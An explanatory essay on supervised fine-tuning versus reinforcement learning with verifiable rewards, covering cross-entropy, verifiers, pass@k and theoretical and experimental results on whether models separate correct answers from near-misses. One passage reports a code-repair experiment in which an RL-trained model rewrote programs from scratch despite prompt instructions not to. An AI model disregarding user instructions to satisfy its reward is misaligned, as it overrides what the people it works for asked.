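# Imitation and Correctness: Whether Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Corrects the Limits of Supervised Fine-Tuning

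## What does each training method reward?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are two ways to train a language model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions from an outside source, such as a human expert or a stronger model. In RLVR, the model produces its own solutions, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Developers use both, often one after the other, for mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check.

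A common view is that SFT teaches a model to sound right but not to distinguish right answers from plausible wrong ones, and that RLVR corrects this. How much of this is true depends on which quantity each method optimizes and on what it means for a model to "distinguish" answers.

### Tokens, demonstrations and cross-entropy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the model will produce that answer 36% of the time.

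A demonstration is a prompt paired with a solution for the model to reproduce. For reasoning tasks, as Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe it, the solution is a chain of reasoning followed by a final answer. The training program feeds the model the prompt and the solution up to some point, looks up the probability that the model gives to the token that really comes next, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise it. The quantity that falls in the process is the cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of those probabilities:

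$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ its solution, both from the dataset $D$; $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability of the solution's $t$-th token given the prompt and all earlier tokens. This version averages the terms for each token, whereas Yu and colleagues sum them. For the three-token answer above, the terms are 0.11, 0.69 and 0.22, which average 0.34. A token with a probability of 0.01 would contribute 4.6.

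The SFT loss has one term for each demonstrated token, no separate term for any other answer, and no measure of correctness. So if a demonstration contains a mistake, SFT lowers the loss by making the mistake more likely.

### Verifiers and the RLVR loop

A verifier is a program that marks an answer right or wrong. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two examples. For the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", the model writes its final answer inside a box, a short piece of code extracts the number, and the verifier compares it with 77. For a request to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the verifier runs the model's code on a few inputs and checks the results, including that the tenth number is 55. These checks, called unit tests, accept any function that returns the right results on those inputs, however the model wrote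 it.

Comparing a model's code with a reference solution is a poor way to judge whether the code works. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* with Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. They scored its programs by BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference. The scores of working and broken programs overlapped heavily, and broken programs often scored higher than working ones.

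An outcome reward turns the verifier's mark into a number, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and it depends on nothing but the final answer. RLVR then runs in a loop. The model samples several complete solutions, or rollouts, to each prompt; the verifier marks them; the training algorithm changes the parameters so that rollouts with high rewards become more likely. Then the loop starts again with the changed model. What the algorithm tries to maximise is the expected reward:

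$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big], \qquad r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the verifier accepts } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward is the probability that a fresh sample passes, averaged over the training prompts. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead uses +1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one, and applies the same value to every token in the response. If a sample passes with probability $p$, the expected reward is then $2p - 1$, so the same model maximizes the expected reward under either scheme.

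The two formulas also average over different texts. In SFT, $y$ comes from the dataset, while in RLVR it comes from the current model. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever chooses the outputs, so text from the current model is called on-policy data. Expert demonstrations are off-policy, so during SFT the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

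*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the name RLVR. Lambert says the team had meant to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". "Verifiable" covers more cases, since a unit test can accept a program that nobody wrote down in advance. He also points out that learning from whether an answer is correct is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and that researchers had been applying the idea to language models since 2022.

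In Tülu 3, RLVR was the last stage, after SFT and a round of training on preferences between answers. Lambert and colleagues used about 30,000 prompts: school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), and instructions with constraints that a program can check. A correct answer earned 10 points, and the objective penalized moving the model's probabilities far from their values at the start of the stage. The 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K.

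Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which had a far larger effect. Its researchers skipped SFT and trained a base model with reinforcement learning, using 16 rollouts per question and rewarding correct answers and the right format for the reasoning and answer. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers skipped SFT because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explored. The rise alone cannot confirm this, because it was measured from the base model rather than from a model that had been through SFT on the same problems. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek used stages of both SFT and reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1 itself. By December 2025, RLVR had become the "de facto new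 major stage" of training, according to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In practice, on-policy data means text from the model or from a recent copy of it, and neither project trained only on text from the current model. DeepSeek's model generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, which the team split into 16 batches, so the model had been updated 15 times before it trained on the last batch. Lambert and colleagues trained the model while generating new text, and always used the second most recent set of samples.

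### One prompt, four answers

An invented example illustrates the difference between the two objectives. The prompt is "Name a prime number between 20 and 30," and the only demonstration gives 23. For simplicity, each answer is a single token, and the model puts all its probability on four answers.

| Answer | Probability | Correct? | Demonstrated? | Outcome reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
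| A: 23 | 0.30 | yes | yes | 1 |
| B: 29 | 0.20 | yes | no | 1 |
| C: 27 | 0.40 | no (3 × 9) | no | 0 |
| D: "Tuesday" | 0.10 | no | no | 0 |

Answer C is a near-miss: plausible but wrong. D is nonsense.

SFT rewards a high probability for 23, the demonstrated answer. The cross-entropy here is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20, and it would be the same if 29 and 27 swapped probabilities. 29 is also correct, but nobody demonstrated it, so it counts for no more than "Tuesday". RLVR rewards any sample that passes the verifier, so 23 and 29 are equally good, and the expected reward is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. Neither method gives partial credit for near-misses, so 27 gets the same 0 as "Tuesday", although the model samples it four times as often.

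The same prompt shows how researchers score a model that gets several tries. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, here 0.50; pass@4 is $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 0.94. For real models nobody knows the underlying probability, so Chen and colleagues draw $n$ samples per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and average this estimate over the problems:

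$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples, picked at random from the $n$, are all wrong. With 2 correct samples out of 10, pass@5 is 0.78. The more obvious calculation, $1 - 0.8^5$, gives 0.67 and is too low on average. The score can change a lot with $k$. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of its test problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

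### Three meanings of discrimination

In this debate, "discrimination" means the ability to tell correct answers from near-misses. Writers use this and similar terms for at least three abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

One is ranking: giving a correct answer a higher probability than a near-miss. The toy model fails, since 27 stands above both 23 and 29. This matters most when software always takes the likeliest answer, because such a system would reply "27" every time. Chen and colleagues have figures that bear on it. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of problems with a single sample. When they drew a hundred samples and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. When unit tests did the choosing, the figure was 77.5%. So the model's own probabilities carried some information about which program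 worked, but they missed most of what the tests could find. (Choosing by the total log-probability, which favours short programs, could be slightly worse than choosing at random.)

When a model generates an answer, its chance of being wrong is the total probability it puts on wrong answers of any kind, which in the example is 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. *Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) calls this the verifier risk. The risk can improve while ranking does not. If the 0.10 on "Tuesday" moved to 29, the risk would fall to 0.40, but 27 would still be the most likely answer. Conversely, if 0.15 moved from 29 to 23, a correct answer would come first, at 0.45, but the model would be wrong exactly as often as before.

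Judging an answer needs a different prompt, such as "Is 27 a prime number between 20 and 30?", and the table doesn't determine what the model would reply. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding et al., 2025) measured how closely the two kinds of reply agree in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It compared the probability the model gave to an answer with the model's preference for "yes" over "no" when asked whether that answer was right. The model's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet it answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. Conversely, it answered "yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but gave "mammal" a low probability as the end of "A poodle is a kind of". Over a whole set of such word pairs, the two scores had a correlation of 0.76. Part of that comes from both scores being higher for true pairs than for false ones. The correlation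 was 0.55 among the true pairs alone and 0.45 among the false ones.

Some of the gap between judging and answering probably comes from the form of the tasks. A judgement is a choice among very few tokens, whereas an answer is a whole sequence, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that each step adds to the difficulty. The two abilities also improve at different rates. In *UQ* (2025), a range of OpenAI models answered hard questions and then judged one another's answers without seeing the answer key. Judging accuracy rose faster than answering accuracy from the weaker models to the stronger ones.

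### The thesis and its two parts

The thesis is that SFT does not teach a model to tell good outputs from bad ones, and that RLVR does. Before the name RLVR existed, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) objected in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that maximising the likelihood of human text does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. They instead used a reward from a second model trained on human comparisons. RLVR replaces that model with a program. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, summarises the thesis by saying that SFT "teaches form" and RLVR "teaches judgment", using a program to check outputs.

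An experiment on repairing faulty Python programs shows why people find this persuasive. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 22,000 human repairs. After SFT, it made small, human-looking edits but was hardly better at fixing the fault. After RLVR, it fixed many more programs, usually by rewriting them from scratch despite instructions in the prompt not to. They attribute this to the size of an edit being visible in every demonstration, while correctness is only implicit. The comparison is not quite fair, because the demonstrations contained the repaired code without any of the reasoning behind it.

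The strength of the thesis depends on whether "discrimination" means generating, ranking or judging answers. For generating, the half about RLVR is nearly true by definition, at least on the training prompts. With rewards of 1 and 0, expected reward is one minus the verifier risk, so raising the reward lowers the risk. But a higher expected reward doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Moving the probability from "Tuesday" to 29 raises the expected reward from 0.50 to 0.60 but leaves 27 ranked first. Neither objective trains judging directly unless a developer adds prompts that ask whether a given answer is right. Without them, any improvement in judging would have to be a side effect.

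The claim about SFT also needs qualifying. A model that gave 23 a probability of 1 would have none left for 27, and Dhanakshirur and colleagues acknowledge that imitating an expert who is always right is enough to satisfy a verifier. But models do not fit their demonstrations perfectly, and users bring prompts that no demonstration covers. The complaint is about how a model distributes the probability it does not give to the demonstrated answer.

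## Why can cross-entropy fall while wrong answers stay likely?

SFT makes wrong answers less likely, but it does the same to correct answers that weren't demonstrated. On the prime-number prompt, a training step raises the probability of the demonstrated answer, 23, and lowers the probability of all others, including the near-miss 27 and the correct answer 29. Nothing in the loss marks 27 as wrong. How much this matters depends on what the model learns about prompts outside the training set.

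### One step on one prompt

A model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If the demonstrated answer is $y$, one step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy changes the logit $z_k$ of answer $k$ by

$$\Delta z_k = \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[k=y]-\pi_k\big)$$

$\pi_k$ is the probability of answer $k$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the bracketed indicator is 1 for the demonstrated answer and 0 for the rest. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this update as a push from the model's current prediction towards a one-hot target, which has all its probability on the demonstrated answer. With a learning rate of 1, the toy model changes as follows.

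| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 23 (demonstrated) | 0.300 | +0.70 | 0.536 |
| B: 29 (also correct) | 0.200 | −0.20 | 0.145 |
| C: 27 (near-miss) | 0.400 | −0.40 | 0.238 |
| D: "Tuesday" | 0.100 | −0.10 | 0.080 |

The step works well here. Cross-entropy falls from 1.20 to 0.62, the chance of a wrong answer falls from 0.50 to 0.32, and 23 becomes more likely than 27. With enough steps, the probabilities of the wrong answers and of 29 would all fall close to zero.

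However, 27 falls furthest only because it was the most likely alternative. If 27 and 29 swapped probabilities, 29 would get the −0.40 change. More varied demonstrations would protect 29. With the original probabilities, if 70% of demonstrations gave 23 and 30% gave 29, the average change would be +0.40 for 23 and +0.10 for 29, and the wrong answers would fall by the same amounts as before. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) finds the same pattern in a mathematical analysis of a single SFT step: the most common correct answer gets the dominant update, and rarer ones get smaller positive updates. But datasets for mathematics and code often contain only one solution per problem.

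Either way, the case against SFT has to rest on new prompts.

### What carries over to a new prompt

In a real network all prompts share the same parameters, so a step on one prompt also shifts the answers to others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses an equation for this shift, which comes from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. After a small step on prompt $x$ with demonstration $y$, the log-probabilities on a new prompt $x'$ change by approximately

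$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid x') \approx -\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x')\;\mathcal{K}(x',x)\;\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the list of errors on the training prompt, here −0.70, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.10. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly the network links the logits of the two prompts, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. The demonstration appears only in $\mathcal{G}$. Its effect on other prompts depends on $\mathcal{K}$, and therefore largely on pretraining.

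Suppose the new prompt asks for a prime between 30 and 40, and two hypothetical networks both take the step from the table above. One network scores a number only by its last digit, and the other only by whether it is divisible by three.

| Answer | Correct? | Change in logit, last-digit network | Change in logit, divisibility network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 | yes | 0 | +0.50 |
| 33 | no (3 × 11) | +0.70 | −0.40 |
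| 37 | yes | −0.40 | +0.50 |
| 39 | no (3 × 13) | −0.20 | −0.40 |

The last-digit network raises 33 because 23 also ends in 3, and lowers the prime 37 because 27 also ends in 7. The divisibility network raises both primes and lowers both near-misses. (Its +0.50 is the +0.70 from 23 minus the 0.20 from 29.) The same demonstration has opposite effects on the two networks only because they already had different features.

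*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Arabic spread several models' probability more widely across answers (raising entropy) without shifting any of it towards the correct ones. Accuracy barely changed. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, whose entropy fell and whose correct answers became more likely in every language tested. The study used only 100 questions per language, so it could easily have missed small effects.

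### Routine tokens and deciding tokens

Worked solutions are long, and many of their tokens have little to do with whether the answer is right. In a 200-token solution, for example, 199 tokens might be routine, such as notation, connecting words and copied numbers, and the model gives each a probability of 0.90. The remaining token determines the answer, perhaps because it specifies whether to add or multiply, and the model gives it 0.30. The total cross-entropy is 22.2 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

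Raising the probability of each of the 199 routine tokens from 0.90 to 0.92 lowers the total loss by 199 × ln(0.92/0.90), or about 4.4 nats. Raising the deciding token from 0.30 to 0.90 lowers it by ln 3, or about 1.1 nats. A model with only the first improvement has a cross-entropy of 0.089 nats per token, compared with 0.105 for a model with only the second. Selecting by cross-entropy would therefore favor the first model, even though it gets the deciding step right 30% of the time and the second does so 90% of the time.

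But gradient descent makes larger updates for tokens with larger errors, rather than choosing between finished models by their total savings. With a learning rate of 1, a step at this point raises the logit of the deciding token by 0.70 and that of each routine token by 0.10. The updates for the 199 routine tokens add up to 19.9, which matters if they all compete for the same parameters. But that total shrinks as the model improves, and would be about 2 if each routine token had a probability of 0.99. Some routine tokens stay unpredictable, because an author may choose arbitrarily between "so" and "hence", but their updates point in different directions in different demonstrations and largely cancel. Dilution therefore delays the learning of the deciding token, and becomes a lasting fault if training stops early or the model is too small to fit everything.

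Putting the whole loss on the deciding token also has drawbacks. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model had to decide whether to intervene. Training on the decision token alone improved its decisions when it didn't reason first, but suppressed its reasoning. Keeping the model's own reasoning in the text, with the loss still only on the decision, preserved the reasoning but didn't improve results on hard cases. Other researchers have tried less extreme token weightings.

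### A worse model with a lower loss

Dhanakshirur and colleagues prove that the mismatch can persist however large the dataset is. In their example, each prompt has three possible answers, of which the first two are correct and the third is wrong. The demonstrator gives them probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0). The learner can pick a model that matches the demonstrator exactly or one from a huge family of memorising models. Each memorising model has one of the two correct answers as its guess for each prompt. It gives that guess probability 5/8, the other correct answer 1/8, and the wrong answer 1/4.

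If no prompt appears twice in the training set, some model in the family assigns probability 5/8 to every demonstrated answer. Its training cross-entropy is −ln(5/8), or 0.47, which is lower than the −ln(1/2), or 0.69, of the demonstrator's distribution. A learner that minimises cross-entropy therefore selects a memorising model that is wrong a quarter of the time, even though a perfect model was available. More data does not help if the pool of prompts is large enough. With $m$ demonstrations and a pool of about $m^2/2$ prompts, the chance that no prompt repeats stays above one in eight.

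The bad model is overfitting, and measuring its loss on fresh prompts would reveal this. On a fresh prompt the memorised guess matches the coin only half the time, so the bad model's expected cross-entropy is (0.47 + 2.08)/2, or about 1.27, against 0.69 for the good one. The example also depends on a family of models in which memorising always brings errors. A model with probabilities (5/8, 3/8, 0) would fit the training data just as well and never be wrong, but the family does not contain it. The proof therefore shows that a low training loss does not guarantee few errors, but whether language models fail in this way has to be measured.

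### Penalising entropy

Dhanakshirur and colleagues' remedy is to add the entropy of the model's predictions to the loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) + \lambda\, H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

$T$ is the length of the demonstration, $H$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Reinforcement learning researchers usually reward high entropy instead, to keep a model exploring. In the three-answer example, the memorising model has an entropy of 0.90 and the demonstrator has 0.69, so the demonstrator's distribution has the lower total loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.08.

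They also prove a general result for a related penalty that comes ever closer to counting the answers with non-zero probability. If there are finitely many patterns of possible answers, and every non-zero probability stays above some floor, the learner's error shrinks towards zero as the data grow. The theorem offers little direct support for the method in practice. Language models give nearly every token some tiny probability, so the floor is very low and the theorem requires far more data than is available. The penalties closest to the theory also did worst in the experiments, and one of them cut accuracy on GSM8K from 47% to 19%.

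The Shannon entropy in the formula did better. The main experiments used Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. MBPP contains introductory Python tasks. "Greedy" means the model always picks its most likely token. The sampled scores use a temperature of 0.8, which slightly favours likely tokens.

| Benchmark | Model size | Training / test problems | Greedy accuracy, SFT → best penalty | Sampled accuracy, SFT → best penalty |
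| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 1.5 billion | 1,000 / 500 | 49.1% → 58.2% | 38.3% → 57.3% |
| MBPP | 1.5 billion | 300 / 200 | 52.7% → 57.1% | 42.2% → 52.4% |
| MATH | 7 billion | 1,000 / 200 | 42.0% → 47.2% | 37.0% → 46.8% |

The best penalty strength varies by benchmark. On GSM8K, accuracy was still rising at $\lambda = 8$, the largest value tested, whereas on MBPP it peaked at $\lambda = 1$ and had lost most of the gain by $\lambda = 6$. Choosing the best setting on the test problems slightly inflates the results, but every penalty tested in these main runs beat plain SFT.

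The gains are about twice as large under sampling as under greedy decoding. Dhanakshirur and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalty removes probability from wrong answers, since greedy decoding ignores everything below the top token. They also note that a model with lower entropy behaves much like one sampled at a lower temperature, which confounds the comparison. In the table, switching plain SFT from sampling to greedy decoding on GSM8K recovers 11 of the 19 points without any penalty, which gives a rough idea of the confound's size.

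The penalty doesn't depend on which answer is correct either; it sharpens the model's existing distribution. On the prime prompt, the most likely answer is 27, a near-miss, and the entropy term on its own raises its probability. With $\lambda$ above about 3.9, a small first step would make 27 more likely than before, although 23 would rise faster and could later overtake it. The penalty therefore relies on the model's most likely answer being correct, or soon becoming so. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives a reason to expect this to hold more often as training proceeds. In SFT of Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K, falling uncertainty about the answer did not at first go together with a rising probability of the correct answer, but later in training it did.

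Dhanakshirur and colleagues also ran a control in which the model learned to output only the final number. They predicted no gain, because the demonstration would then cover the only correct output, and they found no clear gain. At $\lambda = 8$, accuracy fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. This fits their explanation, but a model that is right 11% of the time mostly gives its highest probability to wrong answers, and sharpening those would fail even if the explanation were wrong. They give no score for the models before fine-tuning. Both had already been through instruction training, so part of the gain in the main experiment may come from the penalty limiting the damage from SFT.

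### Learning a rule from correct answers

A mathematics question can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording and punctuation. A demonstrator habitually chooses some over others, and a model can lower its cross-entropy by learning these habits. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study the case where the habits are too varied to learn but the rule for correctness is simple.

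Every prime between 20 and 100 is odd, so when the task is to name one, no correct demonstration can refute the rule "any odd number will do". A learner could match all its demonstrations perfectly, keep this rule, and answer 33. Joshi and colleagues' first theorem needs only two answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate rules, one that accepts only 0 and one that accepts both. The first rule is the true one, so every demonstration gives 0. Maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising cross-entropy, makes the learner copy the zeros on prompts it has seen. Its answers on unseen prompts don't affect the likelihood, so it may answer 1 on all of them. If nearly all prompts are unseen, its accuracy can be close to zero for any number of demonstrations.

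The theorem allows this failure but does not make it probable. A real network trained only on zeros would almost certainly answer 0 on the next prompt too, because it tends to extend patterns, a tendency that does not come from the loss.

The second theorem removes the freedom on unseen prompts. The learner now has one policy per rule, which picks uniformly at random among the answers the rule accepts. Maximum likelihood then favours rules that accept fewer answers. Suppose there are 20 possible answers, of which the true rule accepts 11 and a false rule accepts 10. The rules share one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. The false rule's policy gives that answer a probability of 1/10 and the true rule's policy 1/11, so the likelihood favours the false rule, whose policy is right one time in ten. With longer lists of answers, its accuracy can be made arbitrarily low. A language model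 isn't restricted to uniform policies and would learn to repeat the shared answer, so this theorem applies less to ordinary SFT than the first does.

In place of maximum likelihood, Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that keeps a weight for every candidate rule. It works like this:

1. Start every rule with a weight of 1.
2. For each prompt, give the answer whose supporting rules have the greatest total weight.
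3. Read the demonstration and delete every rule that rejects it.
4. Double the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer.

This learner makes at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of rules. At each mistake, the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstration, so the deletions remove at least as much weight as the doublings add, and the total never grows. The true rule is never deleted, and its weight doubles with each mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the starting total $|\mathcal{R}|$. With 1,000 rules, the learner makes at most nine mistakes.

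Suppose the possible rules are "prime", "odd" and "ends in 3". A demonstration of 29 eliminates "ends in 3". If the learner is then asked for a number between 30 and 40, it answers 31 or 37, which satisfy both remaining rules, and avoids 33, which satisfies only "odd". It can do this without eliminating "odd".

This learner never sees a wrong answer, a reward or a verifier. So in this setting correct demonstrations contain enough information to answer well, and the failure comes from maximising likelihood. This is evidence against the idea that only negative feedback could help. However, the learner is not a practical alternative to RLVR, because it has to store a weight for every rule, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the verifier it is trying to learn.

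Imperfect demonstrators make the problem harder. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's accuracy, a learner needs a number of demonstrations proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ if the demonstrator is perfect, but can need a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ if the demonstrator is imperfect. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that a learner who returns one answer cannot avoid this in general, while a learner who may return two or more can. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. To come within one percentage point of the demonstrator, a learner with one answer must find out which is more common, and that takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. A learner with two answers can return both, but its score is pass@2, so the method still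 relies on something at test time that can tell which answer is right.

### What close imitation guarantees

Defenders of SFT have a good reply to these examples, which puts a number on how far imitating a correct demonstrator rules out wrong answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model $\pi_\theta$ is from the demonstrator $\pi_D$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_D\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D}\left[\log\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]$$

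The expected cross-entropy of a whole answer is this divergence plus the demonstrator's entropy. Training can't change that entropy, so lowering the expected cross-entropy lowers the divergence by the same amount.

Now suppose that the demonstrator is always right, and that the model gives wrong answers a total probability of $w$. All of the demonstrator's probability lies on correct answers, where the model has only $1-w$. The divergence is then at least $-\ln(1-w)$. If it equals $d$, it follows that

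$$w \;\le\; 1-e^{-d} \;\le\; d$$

The same bound holds for the averages of $w$ and $d$ over prompts. On the prime prompt, if the demonstrator answered 23 half the time and 29 the other half, the divergence from the original toy model would be 0.71 and the bound would be 51%, compared with the model's true error rate of 50%. The argument covers every kind of error, including near-misses, and doesn't require negative examples or a verifier.

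The reply also depends on whether data can bring a model this close. In the standard earlier analysis, a mistake puts the imitator in a situation the expert never visited, where it makes more mistakes and drifts further away, so the number of demonstrations needed could grow with the square of the number of steps. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that imitation with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, can avoid the dependence on length altogether. They assume that the set of models under consideration includes the demonstrator, that the model uses the same parameters at every step, and that the total reward stays within a fixed range. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator did no worse on longer tasks. Results on text generation were mostly similar, though less clear.

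Joshi and colleagues give a bound for a demonstrator who is always right. With $m$ demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ possible policies, maximum likelihood has an error rate of at most $6\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)/m$, except with probability $\delta$. For a billion policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the bound is 1.5%.

### Data, length, model class and prompts

The argument against SFT therefore holds only if this guarantee fails. It can fail because there are too few demonstrations, the outputs are long, the set of models doesn't include the demonstrator, or the prompts change.

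A model with a billion 32-bit parameters has $2^{32\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so Joshi and colleagues' bound falls below 100% only after about 130 billion demonstrations. Counting settings is a crude measure, and pretraining surely narrows the choice a great deal. Even so, a theorem of this kind gives no guarantee for SFT on 1,000 worked problems.

Even the most capable model cannot learn some things from few examples. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider facts without any pattern, such as birthdays. They use a language model to classify statements, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, and test it on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. They prove that the model generates errors at a rate of at least about twice its misclassification rate, minus correction terms that they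 expect to be small after pretraining. This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect a base model to invent an answer for at least 20% of birthdays. Their analysis is about pretraining, but it assumes only that the model is fitted to a distribution of text, which is also true of SFT.

The bound uses the divergence over the whole answer, but developers usually watch the average per token, which can look negligible even when the total over a long output is large. A gap of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens, and the bound then permits an error rate of up to $1-e^{-2}$, or 86%. To guarantee at most 5% errors at that length, the gap would have to be below 0.00026 nats per token.

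This worst case occurs only if the whole gap comes from tokens that decide the answer. If most of it comes from differences in wording, the model will be right far more often. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coverage Principle* that the divergence of a whole answer can grow in proportion to its length even in a very simple family of models, and they saw the same growth when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task. Yet drawing several answers and keeping the best one still worked across a range of lengths. Their explanation is that the divergence is an average, while success with $N$ attempts depends on how often the model gives a demonstrator's answer less than $1/N$ of the probability that the demonstrator gives it. They call this the coverage profile, and prove that next-token training can improve it faster than it improves cross-entropy, without the penalty for length.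 The coverage profile can also get worse while the divergence keeps falling, as happened in one of their runs. A model can therefore produce a good answer within a few dozen samples and still be wrong most of the time on a single try.

Foster and colleagues assume that some setting of the parameters reproduces the demonstrator. If none does, the model class is misspecified, which can happen when a small model imitates a much stronger one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error can then grow with the length of the output again. It measures error by the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical distributions. If the best available model is at a distance of 0.001 from the demonstrator, training on cross-entropy can settle on one whose distance is larger by a factor on the order of the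 length, so roughly 0.2 for 200 tokens. Every objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this weakness in the worst case, including objectives that consult the expert during training. A different statistical method avoids it but is impractical to compute. The result does not apply to RLVR, which scores whole answers, and it does not show that RLVR would do better.

**Shifted prompts.** Each of these guarantees averages over prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. If a type of problem is ten times as common in users' prompts as in the training set, the bound on the error rate can become ten times as large. If the demonstrations never include a type of problem, there is no bound for it, however low the cross-entropy. The model's behavior on those problems depends on the features it learned in pretraining, as with the network that learned from 23 to answer 33.

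## Do fine-tuned models separate right answers from plausible wrong ones?

In theory, SFT can leave plausible wrong answers likely, but a real network might still learn to avoid them. Researchers have tested this by measuring what happens to wrong answers during SFT. The results mostly show that wrong answers stay likely when the demonstrations are free text, but not when the model only has to choose a label.

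### Measurements from 2021 to 2025

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on its solutions. Accuracy with one answer per problem kept improving during training, but the chance that at least one of 100 samples was right peaked within the first few passes through the data and then fell. They also trained a second model to judge sampled solutions, using samples labelled right or wrong by their final answers. When this judge picked the best of 100 samples from a 6-billion-parameter model, the results were slightly better than those of a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model answering once. The comparison was uneven because the smaller model had 100 attempts, but that model clearly produced many right answers that it could not pick out without the judge.

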